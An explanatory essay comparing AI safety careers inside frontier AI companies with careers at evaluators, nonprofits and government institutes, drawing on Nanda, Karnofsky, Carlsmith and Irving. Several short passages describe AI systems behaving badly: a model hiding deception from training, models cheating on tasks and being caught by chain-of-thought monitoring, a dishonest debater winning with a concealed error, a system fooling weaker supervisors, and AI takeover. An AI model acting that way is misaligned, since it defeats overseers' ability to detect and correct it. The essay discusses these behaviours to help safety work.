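# Whether AI safety researchers have more impact inside frontier AI companies or outside them

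## The jobs on each side and what "impact" means

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI safety researchers study how these models could cause serious harm, either through people misusing them or through the models acting against their developers' intentions, and how to prevent it. Some of these researchers work for the frontier companies, and the rest work for independent testing organisations, nonprofits, government institutes, universities, think tanks and campaigns. Which group does more to reduce the risk matters to anyone choosing a job in the field, but people who agree about the danger still disagree about the answer. Some critics argue that safety staff inside the companies increase the danger.

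### Inside roles

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the jobs inside these companies that can reduce catastrophic risk: technical safety research, some governance work, writing and running risk policies, and information security.

Technical research includes several kinds of job. Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers intend. One product of their work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, and might spend months working out which internal signals accompany a false answer. Safeguards staff build defences around a model in use, such as monitors that check an AI system's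 actions after the fact for signs that it is slipping out of its developers' control. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such monitors, according to *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026).

Risk-policy staff write the rules on which safeguards the company needs before it trains or releases a more capable model. Anthropic published the first well-known set in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Security staff protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them has the model.

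These jobs are a small part of the companies' hiring. Most of their staff make models more powerful, sell them, or raise money, and a guide from 80,000 Hours advises people worried about catastrophe to avoid such work unless they strongly trust the company's leadership. According to the same guide, some companies have suggested other roles to people who applied for risk-reducing ones.

### Outside roles

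Third-party evaluators test the companies' models or review their safety practices. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published a report in November 2026 on how fast AI research and development is accelerating (Mowshowitz, *AI #194*, 2026). Apollo Research does related work. One typical task, which its founder Marius Hobbhahn mentions in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), is building agents out of language models so that evaluators can test them.

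Research nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI choose their own problems. Redwood developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing proposed explanations of a model's inner workings.

Governments also run institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release and says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its work includes trying to break the safeguards that should stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Its American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI evaluates advanced models for safety and capability, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that it has a part in the administration's plan for testing them before deployment. It is currently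 much weaker than AISI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, that it has no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research.

University groups study both the models and the firms. One Stanford study from late 2025, cited in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, suggested that AI companies had become more secretive. Think tanks supply policymakers with evidence. For example, to measure demand for people who build AI systems, CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to identify AI development jobs in American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. Campaigners organise protests and raise money for candidates. In March 2026 the Stop the AI Race rally gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety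 movement needs normies* puts the turnout between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) reported that by October, political committees that favour AI safety had become major funders in the American midterm elections.

A few jobs fit neither side neatly, such as those of the "somewhat embedded evaluators" at OpenAI that Mowshowitz's *AI #195* mentions.

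### How many people do this work

Nobody has a good count. The companies publish no figures for their safety staff, so outsiders have to guess from public traces.

The best-known attempt to count safety staff inside the companies is Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which Mint reprinted in full. Olson likened investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful. The companies declined to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Anthropic employed 119 of them, which suggests that much of the talent is concentrated in one firm.

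The figure could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). It also counted work on everyday harms, such as chatbots that worsen a user's psychosis, which many people in this debate would leave out. But a search of public profiles misses anyone whose profile gives little detail. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, and Anthropic added that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. That may be true, but none of the three companies offered a better number.

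*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, lists organisations across the field and estimates the full-time staff at each. It estimates that roughly 600 people work in technical safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. About 110 of these are at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which leaves close to 1,000 outside those companies.

The estimates draw on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, followed by what the post calls an intuitive guess. One reader thought the figure of 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind should be over 40. Another noticed that each new edition of the count revises past figures upwards, and calculated that, if the pattern holds, the present total is 50 to 100% too low. The reply was that part of the revision came from a change of model. AISI also now claims more than twice the 50 technical staff listed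 for it, though recent hiring may explain some of the gap.

The two counts differ widely for Anthropic, which has 40 safety researchers in the forum post and 119 in the Glass.ai search. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions, since the post counted teams that work full time on technical safety research, and Glass.ai counted anyone who makes the product safer. Dividing one count by the other would therefore give a misleading ratio of inside to outside staff. The numbers support only a rough estimate of between one hundred and several hundred safety people inside the companies and perhaps a thousand or two outside. Both groups are small compared with the workforce that builds the models, and it isn't clear that they are catching up. The post puts growth in technical safety staff at 21% a year, and one reader's comparison put growth on the capabilities side at 30 to 40%.

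### Counterfactual impact and its relatives

"Impact" in this debate nearly always means counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a researcher finds ten dangerous flaws a year in a company's models. If the company would otherwise have hired someone who found seven, her counterfactual impact there is three flaws a year. Replaceability is the extent to which the next-best candidate would have done the same work.

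The total should also include what the person who doesn't take the company job does elsewhere. Suppose Ana would find ten flaws at the company or six at a nonprofit, and Ben, the runner-up for the company job, would find seven at the company. If Ana takes the company job and Ben goes back to ordinary software work, the total is ten. If she takes the nonprofit job instead, Ben gets the company job and the total is thirteen, so the job where she finds the most flaws is the worse choice. But if the nonprofit would hire Ben in her place and he would find five flaws there, her taking the company job brings the total to fifteen, which makes it the better choice. These numbers are invented, but a real choice also depends on what the runner-up would do, and the researcher has hardly any way of knowing that.

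80,000 Hours considers replaceability a weak excuse for taking a harmful job. The excuse is that someone else would do the job anyway, but the person who gets the offer is probably better at the work than the runner-up, and so would do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit would add to the work done. The guide adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, as Ana's case shows.

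Acceleration means making powerful AI arrive sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. Safety work can have this effect too. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to control and also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. As a rough estimate, if about 1,100 people work on safety and a new technique brings dangerous systems forward by one month, they lose 1,100 months of work in total, or about 90 years of one person's time. Few researchers could make up for that on their own. This estimate assumes that every month is worth the same, which is doubtful. 80,000 Hours points out that a delay now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later if computing power keeps accumulating in the meantime.

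Career capital is anything a person gains from a job, such as skills, contacts or a reputation, that makes their later jobs more valuable. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI and is now AISI's chief technology officer and the British prime minister's adviser on AI. Part of the value of her years at OpenAI may come from how she uses that experience in government. 80,000 Hours also counts character as career capital, and therefore as something a job can weaken.

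### Ways for a researcher to matter

Researchers can have counterfactual impact in different ways. Some produce knowledge that anyone can use, as Redwood did with causal scrubbing. Others get safeguards adopted, which is a separate achievement because a good method can go unused for years. When AISI began its research on AI control (keeping a system in check even if its aims are wrong), no developer had such defences in place, so the researchers had to simulate them, with one team defending and another attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors, though Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist, does not claim that AISI's work was the cause. Adoption can also spread between companies. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's scaling policy seems to have influenced OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

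A researcher can also inform governments and the public. In his first days at AISI, Irving helped get the technical details right in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made at a 2024 summit. Some of this work is more public. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of tests.

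Training new researchers is also a form of impact, though newcomers to the debate tend to forget it. Hobbhahn defended Redwood's record partly by arguing that, even on the harshest reading, it had produced many talented researchers. He also complained that capable mentors worked full-time at the big companies, where they taught few new researchers.

A job can do a lot through one of these routes to impact and almost nothing through another. An engineer who gets a monitor running on every copy of a company's model may publish nothing, and a professor with thirty former students in the field may never have changed a release decision. Much of the disagreement over inside and outside work arises because people have different routes in mind.

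### How the question arose

For a long time there were few safety jobs on either side. The forum post lists only 16 technical safety organisations founded by 2020, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several university groups. In 2021 seven people left OpenAI, partly over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, one of the seven, said that OpenAI had become too commercial. The new company promised to put safety first, and people worried about AI largely believed it. According to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical history, prominent figures in the safety community urged engineers to apply and wealthy allies invested. Many people then equated a safety career with a job at a frontier company.

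Many outside organisations are recent. METR, Apollo Research and AISI all date from 2023, and 30 of the roughly 70 organisations on the list began that year or later. Jobs at them were scarce at first. Hobbhahn guessed in 2023 that there were between two and twenty times as many suitable people as jobs, and feared that some of those turned away would join teams that make models more powerful. Only a handful of people had a real choice between working inside and outside the AI companies until the outside organisations grew.

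There are three competing views. The first is that safety researchers do the most good inside the companies, close to the strongest models, the computing power and the people who decide what to release. 80,000 Hours believes this is true for some roles and some people. The second is that outside work matters more, because company teams pursue a narrow range of strategies while technical work close to policy is short of people. Irving argues this in *Why I joined AISI* and later in *Reflections on AISI*. The third is that safety work inside the companies does net harm. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that it helps the companies scale up their systems and gives them a reputation for care that they can use to resist stricter rules.

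## The case for working inside a frontier company

Frontier AI companies own their models and decide how to train them, which safeguards to add and when to release them. An employee is closer to those decisions than anyone outside. Some benefits of being close exist even at a careless company, but others depend on the company being more careful than its rivals, which can't be true of every company.

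### Models and computing power

Staff at a frontier company can experiment on unreleased models. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post by a researcher who was about to join a company's safety team, describes the work that benefits most from this access. Staff who apply a responsible scaling policy have to test what a new model could help an attacker do and whether its safeguards hold. Others build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a dangerous flaw, to try out ways of finding and removing it. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise models that are better than people at a task, and the newest model is the closest thing they have to one.

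Frontier companies also have the computing power that interpretability research seems to need more and more of, and they can pay for contractors and data labellers at short notice. It is less clear how much the rest of their equipment helps. One reader of the post, who works at a frontier company, thought that people overrate the in-house software, because it allows bigger experiments but makes small ones more irritating, and avoiding it is often more productive. Another reader replied that staff also have enough computing power to run many more small experiments, and recalled teams at Microsoft with the equivalent of about two V100s, an older Nvidia chip, which is less than a student can rent. The first reader agreed about the computing power and the quality of colleagues, so those are probably the real advantages.

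Researchers can get these benefits whatever the company's intentions, but how much they gain depends on the kind of research they do. Highly theoretical work gains little from a bigger computing cluster. The post also concedes that most of the promising research programmes in AI safety began outside the companies, which adopted them once they had shown promise. AI control, for example, came from Redwood Research. Access to the newest models may therefore matter less for having an idea than for testing whether it still works on a system that could do serious harm.

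### From research to a working safeguard

A safeguard only helps if someone puts it into a model that people use. When an outside researcher develops one, someone at the company has to read the work, decide it is good enough to change what they are doing, and build it. A researcher inside the company has a manager whose job is to persuade colleagues to adopt the work, although *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that this doesn't always succeed. This advantage matters more if powerful AI arrives soon, because outside ideas need time to reach the people who could use them.

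Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described the obstacles to getting a method into a production model in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The decision-makers want to know whether the method solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse at anything else, how much it adds to the running cost, and how hard it is to build in.

Academic papers on safety measures often neglect the side effects. Suppose a monitor blocks 99% of requests for help with cybercrime and only 1% of harmless requests. Those results might look excellent in a paper. But if one request in 100,000 is criminal, then out of ten million requests the monitor blocks 99 criminal ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, and no company would want to release it. These numbers are invented, and a researcher needs to know the company's real traffic to calculate the actual ones.

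Nanda uses an Anthropic demonstration as an example of a method that is hard to build in. Researchers strengthened an internal signal in the company's model, Claude, which made Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Doing the same to Google's Gemini with the concept of being ethical would take very little computation. But engineers have carefully optimised the code that runs Gemini, and other teams rely on it, so each team would have to check that the change broke nothing. A separate program that only reads the model's answers would meet much less resistance.

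He concludes that his team is much better placed than any outsider to get a safeguard into Gemini. The team knows which tests matter to the people who run the model, including tests that aren't public. Its members can also write the code themselves, and a busy engineer will accept finished code more readily than a request to write it. He therefore thinks outsiders should aim to convince the safety team, and he praises Redwood and METR for talking to company staff throughout a project.

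Nanda's manager, Rohin Shah, leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. He gave a similar account in December 2025 to Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Shah thinks it is easier to work out what safety work to do than to get it done among a frontier company's competing demands. His agreement adds only limited support because he and Nanda work on the same team, and their company is very large. A smaller company might have fewer teams to persuade.

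If a safeguard improves the product, the company might build it without the safety researcher, whose counterfactual impact would then be small. Nanda used to worry about this argument but now thinks it is mostly wrong. Financial markets have many people whose whole job is to spot missed opportunities, but companies generally don't. Machine-learning engineers tend to fix the problems in front of them, often for good reasons, and preparation for later problems gets neglected even though nobody objects to it. When a problem blocks a launch, they take the quickest fix, which is usually to train the model further on examples of the right behaviour. Nanda thinks this would fail against deception, perhaps because a model could learn to hide its deception. He wants other methods ready before then, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought).

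Risk policies can make companies more interested in preparing safeguards early. Google DeepMind's framework sets an early-warning level below the level at which the company has promised safeguards. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, people in the company became much more interested in preparing defences. Nanda calls such moments "managed crises". A safety researcher's counterfactual impact here is that the company has a safeguard the team had months to prepare, instead of a patch that engineers put together in the week before a launch.

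According to Nanda, most safety staff at Google DeepMind have their effect through a few senior people, such as Shah and Anca Dragan, whom decision makers trust. The others test methods, make them more efficient and gather the evidence that the senior people use. That trust depends partly on the safety team saying when a fear is exaggerated, so that executives listen when it raises a concern. Nanda also thinks that people who join a company just because they care about safety, with no plan for how to be useful, achieve much less than they could.

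All of this could work at a careless company too, and Nanda wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, whatever its leaders believe. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring is good for business because it can catch a model that cheats on its tasks, and engineers could later build stricter controls on top of it. But he would send only certain people to the less careful companies. They need to be good at getting things done in an organisation, find their own opportunities, work happily with people they disagree with about important things, and think independently. Nanda says that he finds it hard to keep a different view from the people around him, and that anyone who finds it as hard as he does probably shouldn't go.

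### What only a frontier company can do

Holden Karnofsky goes further. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, which Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said that only a company competing at the frontier can reduce the risk in certain ways. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, and joined Anthropic in early 2025 to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. The 80,000 Hours guide also lists some actions that only such a company can take, as does *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced the same move. The three lists overlap a good deal, and the actions differ most in how much the company would probably have to give up to take them.

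| Action | Who proposes it | Likely cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Develop cheap safeguards that other companies will copy | Karnofsky | Low, and some also improve the product |
| Try out safety rules that rivals or regulators could adopt | 80,000 Hours, Carlsmith, Karnofsky | Low, until a rule delays a release |
| Do safety research on the newest models and share the results | 80,000 Hours, Carlsmith | Moderate, since it uses computing power and may help rivals |
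| Look for danger in its own systems and report it | 80,000 Hours, Carlsmith, Karnofsky | Moderate or high, depending on what it finds |
| Switch its models to safety research or defence at the right time | 80,000 Hours, Carlsmith | High, because the products lose computing power |
| Coordinate with other developers, or buy them, to keep dangerous systems out of use | 80,000 Hours | High |
| Support regulation and pauses | 80,000 Hours, Carlsmith | High, if the rules have any force |

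An ordinary company might take the cheap actions out of self-interest, but the expensive ones need leaders who will accept a loss. Even Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic crippling itself commercially. The cheap actions are therefore the more dependable part of the case, and Karnofsky focuses mostly on them.

Karnofsky's model comes from farm animal welfare. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy stopped trying to convert individuals to veganism and instead asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. The change was cheap and the companies disliked bad publicity, so a few protesters were often enough. Karnofsky told Wiblin that companies had kept perhaps half of these pledges or more, and that he considered it Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. In AI, someone first has to invent a comparable measure for companies to adopt. Anthropic's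 Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick an AI model into giving dangerous help, are one attempt. Getting such a system to work takes effort, and making it cheap enough for rivals takes more. Karnofsky compares this with solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal.

The comparison also shows the limits of the approach. A hen with more space is better off even if other farms change nothing, but a dangerous AI system from one company could harm everyone. Karnofsky accepts that measures that are easy for companies to adopt will improve the situation, but that getting the risk really low would require government rules for every company.

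Karnofsky also thinks that recruitment can partly offset the "safety tax", the resources a company spends on safety instead of on competing. He argues that many of the best people at Anthropic joined because they wanted a company that accepts this tradeoff. Their talent gives the company some slack, and rivals who want to hire similar people have to become more responsible too. He told 80,000 Hours that this had gone better than he expected, but when Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition could use up the slack within a couple of years, Karnofsky agreed that this was a strong possibility.

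A frontier company can also tell the public what its models do, which helps even if no rival follows. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, finds trends in how people use Claude while protecting customers' privacy. A company's warning about its own product should carry extra weight, because the company has a financial reason to keep quiet. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's view of the danger is unusually credible and that the company should choose carefully when to raise the alarm. But a commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* points out that outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and that some of them dismiss even talk of extinction as self-serving. If such skeptics are common, the company's warnings will mostly persuade people who already understand the industry.

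Companies can also influence policy. According to Karnofsky, politicians see nonprofits as more neutral but also want to know how a rule would affect business, which a company can tell them. In its guide, 80,000 Hours gives its impression that AI companies were instrumental in bringing about the US executive order on safe AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so this influence did not produce a lasting rule.

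Responsible scaling policies show both what a company can achieve by setting an example and how little it may commit to. Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR in 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that the policies were meant to push companies to prepare safeguards and to give regulators something to build on. Many people read them as promises to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, whatever rivals did. Karnofsky says that nobody intended this, and that METR's original material let a company continue openly if its competitors were going ahead with equally poor protection. Other companies copied the policies, but policies with that exception wouldn't stop a race.

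### Staying in the race

Most of these actions work better, or only work, if the company has some of the strongest models. A careful company therefore has to keep up with the others, and critics say this makes everyone go faster. In the situation they often picture, each company would like to slow down but fears losing to the rest, so anyone who races is part of the problem.

Karnofsky disagrees. He told Wiblin that too many people in the industry either don't believe in the danger or don't mind it, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears left the AI companies. He would welcome the delay but thinks the overall result would be worse, because the people left in charge would care less about safety.

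Wiblin objected that the heads of the other companies might be more worried than they admit. Karnofsky doubted it, and said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that they all secretly wanted to slow down. His argument therefore depends on his judgement of what a few executives really want. He is better placed than most people to make that judgement, but few outsiders can check it.

The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* similarly argues that it might be good for a researcher's own company to become more powerful, but adds that this can't be true for all the companies at once. Suppose safety researchers at three companies each help their employer get ahead because they think it is the most careful of the three. At least two of the groups are wrong, and by their own reasoning are strengthening the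 wrong company. A researcher who only wants to build a better monitor doesn't have this problem, because all three companies can have better monitors.

Karnofsky advises people choosing a company to ignore any single promise or clever governance structure, since circumstances change and companies revise their promises. He would show a recruit about twenty things that Anthropic has done and compare them with what its competitors did. He says people who can't judge companies this way should not trust any AI company, and that they can still do a great deal for AI safety.

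Holden Karnofsky says himself that he is not a neutral judge of Anthropic. He is married to its president, who is also a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in its success. This also affected his choice of job. A nonprofit's great advantage is its neutrality, but nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked, so he gave up less by joining Anthropic than most people would. He doesn't think that everyone who cares about AI safety should work there.

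### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith had more to give up, because he had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that investigated how dangerous advanced AI might be, and was known for his independent writing on the subject. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic write the constitution, or model spec, that describes the character and rules it wants Claude to have. He thinks such documents will matter more as AI systems gain influence, and that his background in philosophy suits him to the work.

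Carlsmith begins with a serious objection to his own plan. If an AI system ever tries to take over the world, it will probably be disobeying its spec, so improving the spec would do little good. In one version, a safe spec is easy to write, since it can simply forbid taking over the world, and the hard part is getting a model to obey it. In the other, writing a safe spec is also hard, but developers are likely to fail first at making models obey, so they should work on that. Carlsmith has more sympathy for the first version but gives both some weight.

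He still thinks the work is worth trying. A model could cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, for example by carrying out a foolish request exactly as worded. Many cases also fall between obeying and disobeying, such as when a rule is ambiguous and the model picks the reading that suits it. The spec's content may affect how easily a model learns to follow it. A spec also matters for other dangers, such as people trying to use AI to seize power.

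He adds that he wouldn't be surprised if model specs turned out to matter in ways he hasn't thought of. This is his weakest reason because, as a reader commented below *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the same could be true of many other unexplored projects. His specific reasons are stronger, especially the link between what a spec contains and how well a model follows it, since he expects to see both at Anthropic.

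Carlsmith has another reason for going besides the spec. He had been writing a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, and his plan was still quite abstract. He wants to find out what the plan would take to carry out, what it misses, and what the people most likely to use such methods think. He expects to learn a lot even if he doesn't stay. This reason would apply at any frontier company, but he thinks his work on the spec will go notably better at Anthropic than elsewhere.

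Some people in AI safety would rather focus on limiting or halting the development of the most powerful systems, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint, and they think this is easier to pursue from outside. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that a pause is useful mainly because it gives researchers time for technical work, which somebody still has to do. A company can also promote restraint by testing for danger in a way that others copy, sharing the evidence, and supporting regulation. This last argument depends on the company being careful, since a careless one would have strong reasons to do the opposite.

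Carlsmith makes unusually large concessions for someone announcing a new job. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and believes Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster. He writes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the best plan he knows of relies on either luck or getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem in time. He thinks that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to try. He also admits that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent and that he is adding to that concentration by joining. One reader said the post amounted to a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

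He can believe all this and still take the job because he is asking only whether his own work there would do good. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but says his decision doesn't depend on that.

Carlsmith treats joining Anthropic as an experiment. He isn't confident that it is the best place for him, but thinks this plausible enough to test directly. He has tried to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, has agreed terms for his public writing, and would see losing his ability to write as a strong reason to leave. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes to say so and resign.

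One weakness of the experiment is that the job could change Carlsmith, who has to judge the result. He plans to keep talking to people with other views, but he won't promise to resist every idea that brings him closer to his colleagues' views, since some of those ideas may be right. He also wrote the post before he started the job, so it explains his reasons but can't show whether they were good. If he leaves, he expects it will most likely be for a chance to do better work elsewhere.

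## The case for working outside

Carlsmith joined a company partly to get closer to the technical work. Geoffrey Irving left one in December 2023, moving from Google DeepMind, where he led an alignment team, to Britain's AISI. He thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise policymakers, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to need the newest models and a lot of computing power. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave the institute, he calls this "a bad take" and says he had badly underestimated how much independent researchers could do.

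His argument would apply even to a company that tried hard to be careful and had sincere safety staff.

### How company research narrows

Irving accepts that some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as experiments that need reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at the scale of a commercial model, or full access to the inner workings of the most capable models. Staff sensibly choose projects that their employer makes easy, but over time they can come to believe that these projects are the important part of the field. Shared tastes and some groupthink add to this effect, so safety teams at the companies settle on a fairly narrow range of strategies.

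In June 2026, Irving told Tom Reed, a host at 80,000 Hours, that as he understands it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan some mixture of training a model to have a good character, using models to help supervise stronger models, and watching closely for problems the other two miss. He thinks this could work. But nobody has a strong argument that it will keep working once models are far better than people at most tasks, because all the companies' evidence comes from weaker models.

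Irving suspects that self-selection makes company staff less worried than he is that well-trained models will stop behaving well as they grow more capable. He and Dario Amodei disagreed about this at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei expected good behaviour to last if a model had been trained on plenty of it. Irving is less confident of that, partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot he worked on around 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, and then trained it to write poetry too. It still answered the questions properly, but it would write racist poems. If people with Amodei's view tend to stay at the companies and people with Irving's tend to leave, opinion inside becomes more uniform, and each doubter who leaves, Irving included, makes this worse for the colleagues who stay.

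Irving sees the biggest gap in theory, which he says the companies hardly do at all. Machine-learning researchers rely on experiments because decades of experience have taught them that experiments work, but theory can expose a problem before any model is strong enough to show it. One proposal for supervising very capable models is debate, in which two of them argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems. She found that a dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere. Today's models lose track of an argument after a couple of turns, so a company that tests debate on them might never see this problem, but a theorist can describe it now.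 Barnes made the discovery at a frontier company, so the example doesn't entirely support Irving, but she needed only people and physics questions, which are available anywhere.

The evidence that company research has narrowed is mostly the judgement of people who have left. Irving had a stake in the question, since he used *Reflections on AISI* to advertise for his own successor. He also describes real differences between the companies. Anthropic explains broad values to its model and adds a few firm rules, while OpenAI relies on many more rules and wants its model to defer more to people. Both approaches could still fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to much more capable systems.

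OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* concedes that frontier companies have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of research. It calls for "uncorrelated" outside work in case today's main methods stop working as models grow. OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI created for independent research. The fund has more than £27 million and usually gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million, for work in fields as different as cryptography and economic theory. OpenAI probably didn't invent a claim that plays down its own researchers' advantage, though it may have wanted some goodwill.

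### Why a second strategy can be worth more than a better first one

A hypothetical example shows the value of uncorrelated work. Suppose an approach to alignment has a 20% chance of success if the whole field works on it. If the field instead splits into five teams with different approaches, each approach has only a 10% chance because each team is smaller. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Splitting improves the odds as long as each independent approach has at least a 4.4% chance. But if all five depend on the same assumption and fail together when it is false, the chance is 10%, lower than the 20% from working on one approach.

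Irving has since co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, based on this reasoning. It launched in 2026 under the name Sequent and brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how models learn. Resolution is pursuing several lines of research, none of which it considers likely to succeed alone. According to Resolution, Coefficient Giving has awarded it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

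One of Resolution's aims is to prove an asymptotic guarantee, which would show that, with enough training time and data, a given training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Resolution doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks. It hopes to prove it for simplified learners, then change real training to match the proof's conditions as closely as possible. Another team works on agent foundations, the basic theory of what it means for a system to have concepts, trust others or pursue goals. In its announcement, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the team says that most safety research, including its own, probably won't be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important. A frontier company seems very unlikely to hire a team that takes this position.

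Resolution's founders considered joining a frontier AI company, which would have solved their problems with security and access to models. They stayed out partly because, if they find only obstacles and conclude that alignment is harder than the companies think, they can be louder about it from outside. They also feared they would be drawn into working on the urgent problems of current models, even if the company had promised them freedom to work on something else. They expect some of the same pressure towards uniformity even within Resolution.

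Outside researchers do not necessarily have more varied views than those inside the companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that trains its own researchers, funds them and publishes their work largely apart from the rest of science. Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder and also supports many of the other organisations. A thousand people who learned the subject from the same few sources could share the same blind spot. Diversity is therefore a reason to work outside on problems the companies neglect, but not to leave a company and do the same research elsewhere with less computing power.

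### The missing models

People who favour inside work can reasonably reply that many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers don't appear in small models, so someone without access to a large one may be studying a problem in a system that doesn't have it. The companies also publish some of their results late and others never, so an outsider can spend a year on a discovery that a company team has already made and that an employee could have learned about by asking a colleague.

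Irving replies that the companies don't have the system that matters either. Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence, so researchers have to approximate one. The companies are best at doing this by studying the most capable existing model, but outsiders can design a small experiment that reproduces one particular obstacle, or model the situation mathematically.

His example of an obstacle comes from the board game Go. A program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. A very capable AI system might similarly learn tricks that satisfy supervisors weaker than itself. This effect depends on the gap in ability between the system and its supervisor, so a researcher can plausibly study it by pairing a small model with an even weaker supervisor.

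Small models have also been useful in practice. Owain Evans and his colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without pointing out the flaws, and it also began to praise dictators. The result suggests that a model's traits are linked, so changing one can change others. Some follow-up research, including work at AISI, used freely available models at small scale. Reed suggested that such experiments would be easier inside a company. Irving didn't dispute this, but said the companies lacked the theory teams to make sense of the experiments.

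This answers only part of the objection. Irving admits that superintelligent systems may behave much like today's best models, in which case the companies' experiments will be the best guide to them. Access may also get worse. Resolution expects companies to keep some of their best models from general release for long periods, and perhaps to share them only with organisations that have strong security, which a small nonprofit can't easily afford. Resolution also plans no large training runs of its own. Researchers who need the newest models or full-scale training still have good reason to prefer working at a company.

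The risk of repeating unpublished work is high in areas where the companies have large teams and low in theoretical research, where they have hardly anyone. An outsider can reduce this risk by talking to company staff during a project, as Redwood and METR do. Even a repeated discovery has some value if the first team kept it private, because the repeated work makes it available to other companies and governments.

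### Who can use the results

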